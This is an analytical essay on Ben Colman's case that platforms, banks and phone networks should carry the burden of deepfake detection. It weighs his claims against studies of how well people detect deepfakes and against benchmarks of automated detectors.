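# Ben Colman's argument that detecting deepfakes should not fall on individual users

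## What does Colman argue, and where has he argued it?

Ben Colman, co-founder and chief executive of the American company Reality Defender, argues that the job of detecting deepfakes should fall to the social media platforms, banks and phone networks that carry them, not to the people who see or hear them. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to pass for a real person or event. Fraudsters use deepfakes to pose as a relative or a company director on the phone. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

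Colman's company, Reality Defender, sells deepfake detection to businesses and governments. He writes in *2026 Deepfake Outlook*, an essay on its website, that it was founded in 2021. His biography at the World Economic Forum lists earlier work in cybersecurity at Goldman Sachs and a role at Google. Burt (2026) reported in *KPMG investment in Reality Defender backs hiring spree to fight deepfakes* that the accounting firm KPMG took a minority stake in the company in September 2026. Laws of the kind Colman asks for would bring his company customers.

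The company's product is a detector, software that estimates from the media itself how likely it is to be AI-made. The detector has no original to compare a recording with, so it gives a probability. Colman gave 95% and 62% as examples at the Senate hearing recorded in Iyer's *Transcript* (2024). Upload scanning means that a platform automatically checks a file before or as it publishes it. The main alternative to a detector is provenance, which is information attached to a file, such as a signed record or a watermark, that shows where it came from. Colman objects to relying on provenance because people who make malicious fakes will not attach it. But Weatherbed, in *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is*, quotes him calling the leading provenance standard, C2PA, a fine solution that needs other tools beside it. Reality Defender took a harder line in a post about OpenAI's video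 generator Sora, where it hoped for laws under which detection would rely on the media itself and not on provenance.

### The argument in five steps

Colman makes his case in pieces, across testimony, essays and interviews. Put in order, the pieces run as follows.

1. Fakes now deceive specialists, so ordinary people have little chance. Colman, in *Deepfake Detection Is for Everyone*, an undated essay, writes that everyone on his team of about thirty had at some point doubted their own senses over a clip. He went further in Fast Company's *Sora is even fooling human deepfake detectors*: since Sora's launch, every one of his researchers had taken a fake for real or the reverse.
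2. Nobody can check everything they see. A person's daily intake of posts and videos is so large that verifying each one would be an unreasonable task, even for someone who was good at it.
3. Corrections arrive after a fake has spread. In the Taiwanese and Slovenian elections, Colman told the Senate, fakes reached millions of people within minutes, while the findings that exposed them took hours or days and reached far fewer.
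4. Institutions control the channels and can scan them. YouTube already checks uploads for violence, for sexual images of minors and for copyrighted songs, and a check for AI-made media could join the same queue. Banks already scan incoming phone calls.
5. The duty to detect deepfakes therefore belongs to the institutions.

Colman's evidence from his own staff is weaker than it sounds. A researcher who has mislabelled one clip in several years may still be right nearly all the time, and Colman doesn't say how many clips his staff judged correctly or incorrectly. His point about volume doesn't depend on this evidence, since even someone who never made a mistake would tire. He has also qualified his comparison with existing upload checks. Checks for child abuse imagery often match a file against a database of known images, but he told an interviewer in 2024 that no such database exists for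 deepfakes and that building one would be futile. A deepfake check at upload would therefore have to estimate whether a file is fake instead of looking it up.

Colman also argues, partly on grounds of fairness, that people who are able to scan for deepfakes should not have a duty to. He writes in *Deepfake Detection Is for Everyone* that if only some people have a detector, they have access to the truth while everyone else lives without knowing real from fake, which adds to the distrust that deepfakes already exploit. He gives this as a reason for his company's early decision not to sell to consumers. By building detection into a content moderation system, a newsroom or a call centre, the company could cover billions of people without their having to run a scan.

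Others in the industry have reached the opposite conclusion. Zohaib Ahmed, chief executive of the voice-cloning company Resemble AI, told the same Senate hearing that his company had grown tired of waiting for platforms and had put a free detector online, where anyone could upload a file. Colman would answer that piecemeal scanning like this puts the burden back on users, though his own company now also offers free scans through an interface meant for developers. If fairness is the reason for not leaving detection to users, it also favours a legal requirement over sales to willing institutions, because a customer whose bank has not bought a detector is as exposed as a person who cannot afford one.

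Colman wants a legal requirement because he does not expect platforms to act on their own. He told Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*, that platforms know of the problem and could solve it, but will do nothing "until regulations catch up". *Does Big Tech Actually Care About Fighting AI Slop?* (2026), AI Foundation's summary of an article in The Verge, reports his view that platforms have embraced deepfakes because inflammatory material keeps users engaged.

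### The record from 2024 to 2026

Colman made his fullest public statement on 16 April 2024, before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In his written testimony for Reality Defender, he urged Congress to require the removal of dangerous deepfakes so that platforms could no longer leave the matter as "yet another chore and decision for the average American". He also praised the proposed Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, and in his spoken remarks he asked for penalties on platforms that fail to stop the spread of fakes.

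Colman opened his spoken testimony by playing three recordings in which Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, seemed to declare himself a diehard fan of the Red Sox, then the Royals, then the Yankees. He asked the audience to work out which were real, then revealed that all three were fake. The demonstration was dramatic and showed how easily someone can clone a senator's voice. But it was a poor test of whether listeners can spot a fake, because none of the clips was genuine and nobody recorded the guesses.

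Later in the hearing he said that his parents and grandparents "just don't stand a chance". They do not need to recognise ransomware, he said, because their email provider blocks it, but nobody does the same for them with deepfakes. He developed the comparison in a June 2024 interview with Witts (2024), *The Danger Of AI Deepfakes With Reality Defender CEO Ben Colman*. Early antivirus programs made people choose which files to scan. Today the scanning runs all the time, and people notice it only when their email service tells them that it has blocked a message. Colman expected deepfake detectors to develop the same way. He hoped that within about two years his clients could scan all their media, communications and browsing, a good deal more than upload scanning covers, with much of the computation on their own devices.

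In *The limits of AI-based deepfake detection*, a Help Net Security interview from 22 November 2024, Colman says users "cannot and should not be required" to rely on their own senses. This combines a factual claim with a moral one, and the moral claim could hold even if the factual one were false, since people might be able to spot fakes and still fairly object to having to. He also calls public awareness immensely important but insufficient. At the earlier Senate hearing, when Senator Mazie Hirono asked about teaching voters what to expect, he recommended the method large banks use with their staff, sending people fake scams over weeks and months and then showing them what they missed.

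In July 2025, Colman addressed companies instead, in a World Economic Forum article titled *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive*. It opens with a fraud against the engineering firm Arup. An employee in Hong Kong authorised 15 transfers worth $25.5 million after joining a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Colman repeats that people barely beat chance at spotting fakes, yet he recommends staff training, safe words for sensitive conversations, delays on large payments and calling back on a number the company has already verified. He also describes a failed fraud at Ferrari, where an executive ended a call from a cloned voice of the chief executive after asking a question that only the real man could answer.

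For employees, this is partly a retreat from the view that detection is not the individual's job. However, most of these measures do not require anyone to judge whether a voice sounds real. Calling back a known number works equally well against perfect and clumsy fakes. An employer can also set and enforce these procedures, which a grandparent at home does not have.

Reporters returned to Colman when Sora 2 was released in the autumn of 2025, and he gave Weatherbed his plainest statement: "The average person should not worry about deepfake detection." He said the job belongs to platforms and their trust and safety teams, the staff who handle abuse and fraud. In *2026 Deepfake Outlook* he blamed the spread of fakes on regulatory inaction throughout 2025 and predicted that bipartisan legislation for proactive protection would appear in 2026. He was still calling for such rules that year in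 *Five Seconds to Fraud*, an interview on the Cyber Sentries podcast, and complained that current regulations require nothing of social media platforms.

Colman has said little about phone companies. He told the Senate that banks scan every incoming call and that nobody protects ordinary consumers, which implies that somebody should, but he did not name the phone networks. In the podcast, telecoms firms come up only as one of the places where his company's product is integrated. A demand that networks scan their customers' calls would follow from his reasoning about grandparents and email, but it goes beyond what he has said. It also raises questions about listening in on private conversations that a check on public uploads does not.

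### Remove, filter or warn

Colman is less consistent about what should happen once a detector has flagged something. His written testimony calls for removal, and in his opening remarks to the senators he said that the law must make platforms responsible for urgently detecting and removing dangerous deepfakes. Under that rule the user would have nothing to decide, but somebody at the platform would have to judge whether a clip is dangerous, because a detector estimates only whether it is AI-made. Colman knows that an AI-made clip isn't necessarily dangerous. In the Cyber Sentries interview he wonders whether a deepfake of Tom Cruise is entertainment, satire or an attack on the actor's likeness, and he calls a deepfake made with the subject's permission an avatar.

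In *Deepfake Detection Is for Everyone*, Colman asks platforms to "silently protect" their users from deepfakes, as they already do from other malicious activity and illegal content. The comparison with email fits this demand best, because the email provider stops a virus without the recipient having to think about it.

His most modest request is for a warning. At the same Senate hearing, right after the remark about email, he said "the bare minimum" would be to tell people that something might be fake and let them decide whether to see it. Two years later, on the podcast, he again wanted platforms at least to scan content, tell users whether it is AI-generated and let them decide what to do. He said he would keep all AI-generated content from his children but watch some of it himself.

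When a platform warns that a video may be AI-generated, the user still has to decide whether to believe the label, whether the video misleads, and whether to act on it. That is much less work than examining the video for flaws, but it is still a "decision for the average American", which Colman complained about in writing on the day he first proposed warnings. His demands for warnings and for removal are compatible if warnings are the minimum and removal is required in the worst cases, and the words "bare minimum" support that reading. He has not said which cases call for removal, which a law would have to specify.

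### His case against self-labelling and community notes

In his undated essay *Why TikTok's New Deepfake Policy Falls Short*, Colman criticizes the platform's plan to have users declare AI-made videos and let other users report undeclared ones. He argues that people who make deepfakes to deceive will not label them, and that asking them to is like asking criminals to disclose their crimes. He also expects untrained viewers to flag genuine videos and miss fakes, and some to use the report button against people they dislike. He proposes replacing both measures with automatic detection, "the kind offered by Reality Defender".

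His remarks to the Senate about Google are somewhat at odds with this. After disclosing that he used to work there, he praised its requirement that uploaders confirm whether their media is AI-generated. He seems to favor this rule because uploaders who hide their use of AI may lose their accounts, whereas his written testimony complained that people who ignore self-labelling face no consequences. But a penalty deters only people who expect to be caught, so the rule still needs a way to identify false answers, either with a detector or through reports from viewers, which he distrusts.

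He objects that community notes, the corrections that volunteer users write and X (formerly Twitter) attaches to posts, come too late. He told the senators that they take effect only after a post has been shared a hundred million times, and on the podcast he said a million. Neither figure is a measurement. The objection repeats the third step of his argument, that the correction comes after most of the audience has left.

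His favourite example is an image from May 2023 that appeared to show an explosion at the Pentagon. In Iyer's transcript, he said that no regulation required the platform to scan for AI-made images on upload, so users shared the picture millions of times before community notes flagged it. By then, he said, it had caused a "hundred billion dollars flash crash" in the market, which later recovered. Reality Defender detected the image by frequency domain analysis, which separates a picture into coarse and fine patterns, where image generators can leave traces. On the podcast he added that the company had caught it in real time and that its clients had the information while most platforms let the image go viral. He repeated the hundred billion dollar figure there but named no source for it on either occasion, so it is best treated as his claim.

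## Can people recognise a deepfake by eye or ear?

Colman's own evidence doesn't show whether people can recognise a deepfake. All three Blumenthal clips he played for the senators were fake, so a listener who could hear no difference would have scored 100% by always answering "fake" and zero by always answering "real". To measure the ability, a tester has to mix genuine recordings with fakes, write down people's answers, and count both the fakes they accept and the genuine recordings they reject. Zohaib Ahmed's demonstration at the same hearing came a little closer. According to Iyer's transcript, he played four clips, said that one was real and then revealed which. But he asked the audience to guess in their heads, so there are no results.

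Colman reports that fakes have fooled his own specialists, and specialists elsewhere describe the same experience. According to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, no longer trusts his own eyes and says that fakes now evade tools he built to catch them. These accounts make it plausible that the best fakes fool trained people, but they give no error rate, which has to come from experiments.

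### Faces and videos

In most experiments, people see equal numbers of genuine and fake items, so someone who guesses at random will get about half right, as will someone who calls everything real. A score of 50% therefore shows no ability to tell them apart, and a score slightly above that shows little. If a person recognises a share k of the items and guesses the rest, their expected score is k + (1 − k)/2, so a score of 60% corresponds to recognising only one item in five.

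The usual baseline is *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, in which Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Overall accuracy was 55.54%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.87% to 62.10%, so they could not rule out pure guessing. People scored 62.08% on audio, 57.31% on video, 53.16% on images and 52.00% on text, and the interval for each medium also included 50%. The audio figure rests on only eight results and is very imprecise, with an interval of 38% to 83%.

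Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found nearly the same average accuracy for faces alone, 56.1% across 36 studies and 13,197 people, and concluded that this was above chance. The disagreement over that small margin hardly matters to Colman's argument, because accuracy so close to chance is too low to rely on. His own figure of 55–60%, in the 2025 World Economic Forum article, is a fair summary of these averages.

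The averages combine very different results, though. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 2,203 students to rate 200 faces each, half of them photographs and half made with StyleGAN2, an image generator from 2020. The students were right 49% of the time. They accepted 67% of the real faces as real, but also 69% of the fakes, so they tended to answer "real" for both. The researchers had removed fakes with visible flaws, which made the task harder. In a second experiment, 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second videos, again half of them fake, and judged 63% correctly. They recognised three quarters of the genuine videos but only half of the fakes.

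Newer generators do not always lower these scores. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators, with chance again at 50%. Before any training, people who judged single images scored 57–58% on StyleGAN2 but 75–82% on the image generator in GPT-5, released in 2025, and 88–89% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The more recent faces tended to look too polished and idealised, and untrained people noticed. These results count against the idea that ordinary viewers get worse at spotting fakes with every release. Still, newer image generators have come out since 2025, and a forger can make many faces and keep the most convincing one.

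Fakes that combine sound and picture offer more clues, but people still did not detect them reliably. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, showed 110 people two sets of 40 videos, each with 20 real and 20 fake. In one set, the fakes had an altered voice, an altered picture or both. Participants scored 63.3% on one of the two sets and 59.5% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. The fakes came from collections several years old.

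People do much better with speakers they know. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, participants correctly judged 85% of genuine presidential videos and 87% of fake ones. People caught 72% of the fakes that used an improved synthetic voice instead of an actor's. In Chen and Goh's *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people aged 21 to 40 each judged two real and two fake clips of public figures, and they got 76% right. Viewers probably do better because they know how these politicians talk and what they would never say, though some of Chen and Goh's participants may have already seen the clips on YouTube. Most of the face studies use portraits of unfamiliar people, so they are good evidence about fake profile pictures but weaker evidence about somebody who impersonates a colleague.

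### Voices

Phone fraud depends on the voice alone. In the largest recent test, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 players of an online listening game made 35,532 judgements. Each round played one clip, which was genuine half the time, and players could replay it as often as they liked. They were right 68.7% of the time overall, and 61.3% of the time on fakes from commercial voice services, which any fraudster can rent. Müller is also affiliated with Ahmed's company, Resemble AI.

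Accuracy on fakes has barely changed since the 2021 version of the game, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine speech has fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before but have grown suspicious of real speech. The second claim is well supported. The first doesn't follow, because a listener who has become worse at telling real speech from fake can still catch the same share of fakes by calling more recordings fake. Either way, people now mistake genuine recordings for fakes more often. Colman's demonstration could not have revealed this kind of mistake, such as hanging up on a real call from a daughter in trouble.

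A grandparent targeted by a scam call is more likely to wonder whether the caller sounds like their grandchild than whether the voice is synthetic. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested both questions in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two real people chosen for their similar voices, the typical listener gave that answer only about one time in nine. In the other experiment, 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or cloned. Half were cloned, and listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

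The clips in those experiments averaged about five seconds, and listeners judged longer ones more accurately. The voices also belonged to strangers, so the experiments don't show whether a mother would be better at recognising a clone of her own son's voice, which is the most important question for family fraud. The results for presidents suggest that she might be, but she would have no picture to help her and might be frightened.

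Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, came closest to the content of a scam call. They wrote short scripts about bank fraud, unpaid tax and prizes, and had both AI voices and human speakers perform them. Listeners were right 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. That figure is weak evidence, because there were only 22 listeners and 16 clips, from two human speakers and two artificial voices. The human speakers may also have sounded less natural than people in conversation, because they were reading a script with the "ums" already written in. The listeners' reasons are more useful than their score. They took pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a human speaker, but the AI voices had all of these.

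### Overconfidence

People often don't realise how badly they judge deepfakes, which makes their mistakes more harmful. Hashmi and colleagues' participants rated their confidence about 12 percentage points above their real accuracy. Chen and Goh's participants were as confident about fakes as about genuine videos, although they judged the fakes less accurately, and Bhatti and colleagues' listeners often gave wrong answers with moderate to high confidence. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' students, however, were less confident when they judged fakes. When people feel sure that a fake is genuine, advice to "check if something seems off" doesn't help them, because they see no reason to check.

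Laboratory tests can also make people seem better or worse at recognising deepfakes than they are in real life. In a post about the hacker conference DEF CON 34, Reality Defender argues that real targets do worse than people in a test because they get no warning that a fake is coming and are busy with their work. This is reasonable, but the company is making an argument rather than reporting a measurement. Tests of perception also have to exclude most of what people normally rely on, such as the number that is calling, the time of day and whether the request makes sense, so they cannot show how well people use this information.

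### Training and pooling

Colman told the senators that the simulated scams that banks send their staff are "the only thing that works", and he imagined something similar for the public on a very large scale. None of the studies here tested that proposal, but several tested its central method of letting people judge whether something is fake and then showing them the answer.

Training and other aids help people detect deepfakes, but mostly by a modest amount. Diel and colleagues found that accuracy rose to 65.14% in experiments with some aid to detection, but the aids included AI support, so not all of the improvement came from people getting better at seeing or hearing fakes. Stockner and colleagues' figure for faces was 62.2%. Müller and Choong's players scored 67.0% in their first five rounds and 71.0% after more than fifteen, then stopped improving after about twenty. Part of that small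 rise may come from weaker players giving up. *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* found that showing people examples beforehand did almost nothing. Somoray, Miller and Holmes, in their review *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, call the results of such interventions mixed.

Hashmi and colleagues told participants the right answer after every video, then showed them the same videos again. Accuracy rose to about 68% on both sets, so participants still misjudged nearly a third of the videos after being told the answers. They also got some videos wrong that they had judged correctly the first time.

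Guo and colleagues got the best results, using training videos of five minutes or less and a few practice questions. One group learned general signs of fakery, and the other learned the signs of the specific generator used in their test. The table shows accuracy on single images before and after training.

| Generator | General training | Training on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
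| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

Five months later, 342 of the participants returned and showed no significant decline, so people can learn this skill and keep it. But the target of a fraud doesn't know which generator was used, and a public campaign could offer only general training. As the right-hand column shows, general training did not improve detection of GPT-5 faces and made people worse at detecting Stable Diffusion's. Every group also received some training between the two tests, so practice may explain part of the gains.

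Pooling many people's judgements can improve detection more than training any one of them. *Warning* measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen fake looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine clip, so guessing would score 50%. Individual listeners scored about 74%, but averaging all listeners' answers to each clip raised the score to about 95%.

Pooling judgements works because people's separate mistakes cancel out, but it cannot remove a mistake that most of them share. Suppose that seven in ten viewers would spot a certain fake. A majority of eleven independent viewers would then catch it 92% of the time. If only three in ten would spot it, the majority would catch it 8% of the time, which is worse than a single viewer would do. Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) found this pattern in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, using ten judgements on each of 96 videos. Their crowds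 rarely rejected a genuine video, but pooling could not recover the fakes that most people missed. A crowd also takes time to assemble, so it might help a platform review a post but not a person on a phone call.

These findings don't rule out Colman's suggestion, because simulated attacks can also teach people to check before they act. An employee who receives a fake phishing email learns to stop before clicking, whether or not the email looked odd. For deepfakes, the useful lesson would be to call back before paying. That habit may well be teachable even though the ability to hear a fake is not, but Colman gave the senators no figures for it. The method is also poorly suited to voters. A bank can deceive its own staff to train them, but a government that sent the public deepfakes of candidates before an election would add to the number in circulation and probably deepen the distrust of genuine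 recordings that Müller and Choong measured.

### Checking the request instead of the voice

The two frauds in Colman's 2025 article show the difference between recognising a fake and checking a request. At Arup, which lost $25.5 million, the familiar colleagues on the video call must have seemed to confirm the request. But whoever controlled the call controlled everyone who appeared on it. The Ferrari executive heard a cloned voice that, Colman writes, perfectly reproduced the chief executive's southern Italian accent. He didn't need to hear a flaw in it, because he asked a question that tested what the caller knew.

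The two cases Colman selected cannot show how often such questions work, and a fraudster who has read a victim's email might know the answer. Callbacks and safe words are more reliable. Neither requires people to recognise a fake voice by ear, so the poor scores in the listening experiments are not evidence against them.

Individuals can use them too. The fake Biden call in New Hampshire displayed the phone number of a prominent local Democrat. David Scanlan, the state's secretary of state, told the Senate hearing that acquaintances began ringing her to ask what the message meant. She quickly worked out what was happening and reported it to the attorney general. Nothing in his account suggests that the callers had recognised a synthetic voice. The request puzzled them, so they contacted the person it seemed to come from, which was enough to start exposing the fake.

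This kind of check only works when there is somebody to ring. A family can agree on a safe word, but that would not have helped a stranger looking at the picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, who could only wait for other reports. Colman is right that most people cannot reliably judge a good fake from the sound or picture alone, and his case is strongest for unfamiliar faces and voices. His remark that his parents and grandparents "just don't stand a chance" is stronger than the experiments support. They can protect themselves against a caller who wants money without having to judge the voice, provided that somebody has taught them how and they remember it under pressure.

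## Can automated detection do better at the scale of a platform?

The platform that carried the fake Pentagon picture could have run a detector on it. Colman's argument depends on such detectors working on millions of files a day. Human accuracy is a low standard, and beating it isn't enough, because a platform checks so many files that even a small error rate affects many users.

### From a file to a score

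Colman described his company's method on the Cyber Sentries podcast. Several models check each file for traces that generators leave behind. Some analyze the pixels within a frame, and others analyze how the picture changes over time. For sound, the software turns the recording into a spectrogram, an image showing how strong each pitch is at each instant, and vision models analyze that image. The system then combines the models' outputs into one probability.

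The company trains and tests its models mostly on impersonations of people, Colman cautioned, posting as bpcrd (2025) in *Launch HN*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The models are therefore less proven on other subjects, such as explosions, although he says they caught the Pentagon image.

Combining models helps for the same reason that pooling listeners' answers does, and it fails in the same way when models trained on similar examples miss the same fakes. In *Why Lab Benchmarks Fail Real-World Deepfake Detection*, Reality Defender's chief technology officer, Lisle, argues that several models are exponentially harder for a forger to beat than one, but that is true only if the models fail on different fakes.

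The institution then chooses a threshold, the score at which it acts. A false positive is a genuine file that the detector flags as fake, and a false negative is a fake that it passes as genuine. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but flags more genuine files, and raising it does the reverse, so reducing both errors at once requires a better detector.

Colman says most scores are close to zero or 100%, which would make it easy to choose a threshold. But a confident score can still be wrong. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested a detector made by their own company, BitMind, and found that its scores became much less reliable as probabilities after files were heavily edited or compressed.

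### A million uploads

How often a flag is right also depends on the base rate, the share of scanned uploads that are fake. Suppose a platform scans a million uploads with a detector that catches 95% of fakes. The rates in this table are illustrative and don't describe any particular product.

| Base rate | Genuine items wrongly flagged | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
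|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |

The detector in the first row judges 95% of all files correctly, yet about five in six of its flags are wrong because genuine files outnumber fakes by 99 to 1. If p is the base rate, d the share of fakes caught and f the false positive rate (the share of genuine items wrongly flagged), the share of flags that are right is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). When fakes are rare, f must be below about pd for most flags to be right. A platform where one upload in a thousand is fake therefore needs a false positive rate below 0.1%.

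Base rates differ greatly between settings. Hany Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. At that base rate, 95% of the flags from even the detector in the first row would be correct. But upload scanning also covers holiday videos that hardly anyone watches, where fakes are presumably rarer. Colman says some clients find "double-digit numbers" of callers or faces in identity checks to be AI-made, without saying whether he means a count or a percentage. A detector could work well on identity checks and still be unusable for scanning every upload.

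### Results outside the laboratory

In his 2025 World Economic Forum article, Colman wrote that the best automated detectors suffer "45-50% accuracy drops" on real-world deepfakes. The figure matches the results of *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which collected video, audio and images that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. On this material, detectors' AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. AUC is the measure that *Warning* used for its listeners, and guessing scores 0.5 on it.

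Those drops applied only to open-source models used as downloaded. Nine of them had scored 0.87 to 1.00 on older test sets and fell to 0.43 to 0.63, which is close to guessing. Colman's wording suggests the finding covered products like his own, but commercial detectors did much better. Lisle, his chief technology officer, reports the measure correctly.

The best commercial detectors correctly judged 78% of the videos, 89% of the audio and 82% of the images. None reached 90%, Chandra and colleagues' lower estimate for trained analysts. The material was harder than ordinary uploads because people often submitted items they could not judge themselves. The audio result may be too favourable because, when the labellers could not trace a recording to its source, they called it fake only if they heard signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

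A detector's flags are less reliable when fakes are rare. About 99% of the best image detector's flags were right, although it missed 29% of the fakes. The test contained 1,191 fake images and only 759 genuine ones, according to *Revisiting Simple Baselines For In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025). Those figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of genuine images. If only 1% of a platform's uploads were fake, roughly four in ten of the detector's flags would be right.

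*Revisiting Simple Baselines* also reports that a simple open-source model was 81% accurate on these images, almost matching the best paid product's 82%.

Fake video is harder to detect. On the same collection, BitMind's detector had an AUC of 0.822, above the best commercial product's 0.79. When Miyachi and Uys allowed BitMind's detector to flag only 1% of genuine videos, it caught 24% of the fakes. In a million uploads with 10,000 fakes, it would catch 2,400, miss 7,600 and wrongly flag 9,900 genuine videos.

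A threshold that works on one kind of footage may not work on another. In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) tested published detectors on real footage of speeches, briefings, legislatures and protests. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of genuine videos, the detectors flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of this footage.

Everyday processing causes errors too. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) found that ordinary image compression or enhancement could significantly worsen detection. *AUDDT* (Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025), whose team includes a Reality Defender researcher, tested a widely used open-source speech detector. It often labeled real speech as fake after harmless processing, such as cleanup by voice-enhancement software. A bank customer whose phone suppresses background noise could trigger such a false positive.

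Colman also writes that systems analysing voice, video and behaviour together reach 94–96% accuracy "under optimal conditions". He does not name the systems or the test, or give a false positive rate. If such a system missed fakes and flagged genuine media at the same rate, it would perform about as well as the detector in the first row of the table.

### Tests of Reality Defender

Two outside tests, from 2025 and 2026, name Reality Defender, and their results are very different. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, September 2025) tested nine commercial tools on political images from social media. Reality Defender was the most accurate, at 93.5%, and missed 5.5% of the fakes. However, about 86% of the images were fake, so a program that called every image fake would have scored 86%. Reality Defender's published rates imply that it wrongly flagged about 4 of 32 genuine images. With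 so few genuine images, its actual false positive rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 28%. The paper gives no video result for Reality Defender. The three commercial tools it tested on video were all less accurate than calling every video fake.

The audio results were much worse in *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, published in May 2026 by Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI. Reality Defender flagged 53.7% of genuine clips as fake. It missed only 3.6% of the fakes, but returned no verdict on 17.2% of the clips, including all those shorter than 1.5 seconds. It also took about one and a half times as long to process a clip as to play it, which is too slow for a live call. That time includes sending files over the internet, however, and may not reflect Reality Defender's streaming product.

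Podonos has also worked with Resemble AI, the competitor that came first in the May test. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't explain the result, since every other commercial detector wrongly flagged less than 9% of the genuine clips. Reality Defender's default threshold may have been too low, and Podonos published no results at other settings. The company's researchers have built a better system. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reports that it reached a 5.5% equal error rate in an earlier competition on synthetic speech, meaning that at one threshold it wrongly flagged 5.5% of genuine speech and missed 5.5% of fakes. But a customer who kept the default settings would have got something closer to the May result.

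Colman told the podcast that the research firm Gartner had named his company, Reality Defender, the market leader. In its summary of Gartner's note, the company attributes this to its capital, distribution and platform, and gives no error rates.

Other companies' results support Colman's general claim that machines can detect deepfakes much more strongly. By October 2026, 13 of the 28 systems on the Podonos list were at least 95% accurate, up from two in May. Neural Defend, which employs Selvarajan and colleagues, had the highest accuracy, at 99.93%, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of genuine clips, the rate in the table's second row. Reality Defender's figures had not changed since May.

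The 0.1% figure applies to short, clean recordings in English. Later entrants to the list ran their own detectors, sent in the answers and saw their scores before deciding whether to publish them. The genuine clips came from public collections, which developers may have used to train their detectors. Podonos has prepared telephone-quality versions of the same clips, but Selvarajan and colleagues report that no results for them had appeared by the end of October. A bank therefore cannot assume that a detector would do as well on its calls.

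### New generators

In the Hacker News thread, Colman wrote that new generation methods emerge every few weeks and "invalidate prior assumptions". He told the podcast that the company updates its models several times a month to keep up. But he also wrote on Hacker News that retraining is often unnecessary, because generators built on the same technique leave similar traces. His claims can both be true if most new generators refine a known technique.

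Updating a detector helps. Chandra and colleagues retrained an open-source audio detector on part of their 2024 collection, and its AUC on the rest rose from 0.43 to 0.91. Miyachi and Uys compared successive versions of BitMind's detector on fakes from generators that the oldest version had not been trained on. AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. The newer versions may have been trained on those generators, so the gain shows that a detector can catch up after a new generator is released, but not how many fakes it misses before then.

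In *2026 Deepfake Outlook*, Colman also replies that deepfakes exist to fool humans, not machines. It is true that a scammer wants to convince a grandparent rather than software, and a clip that sounds perfect can still contain traces that only software detects. But Colman also writes in the same essay that generators now "routinely hide their own artifacts". If every platform ran a detector, forgers would have to fool machines too before they could reach anyone.

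Forum users worried that forgers would use the company's service to practise. Colman replied that the company watches for unusual traffic and limits free accounts to 50 scans a month. Those limits make practice harder only on his company's service, and forgers can also learn from whether a platform lets their uploads through.

### One signal among many

In the same thread, one user said that detection would do more harm than good because it would flag so much genuine material. Another asked how the makers of a "black box algorithm" could convince a jury that its result was not a false positive. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) describes most deepfake detectors as black boxes. If a detector wrongly flags someone's video, that person cannot point to the step that went wrong. A court can learn little from a score of 97% without error rates measured on similar recordings.

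Colman's general answer on the podcast is that no tool is a complete solution and that clients should treat a score as one signal among several. They can block or escalate automatically when confidence is high, and ask for more information when it is lower.

This is his best reply, and arithmetic supports it. When 1% of calls are fake, the odds that a given call is fake are 1 to 99. The detector in the table's first row is 19 times as likely to flag a fake call as a genuine one, so a flag raises the odds to 19 to 99, or 16%. Suppose the caller also asks to pay a new recipient, and that this request is ten times as common in fraudulent calls as in ordinary ones. If the two signals are independent, the odds become 190 to 99, or about 66%.

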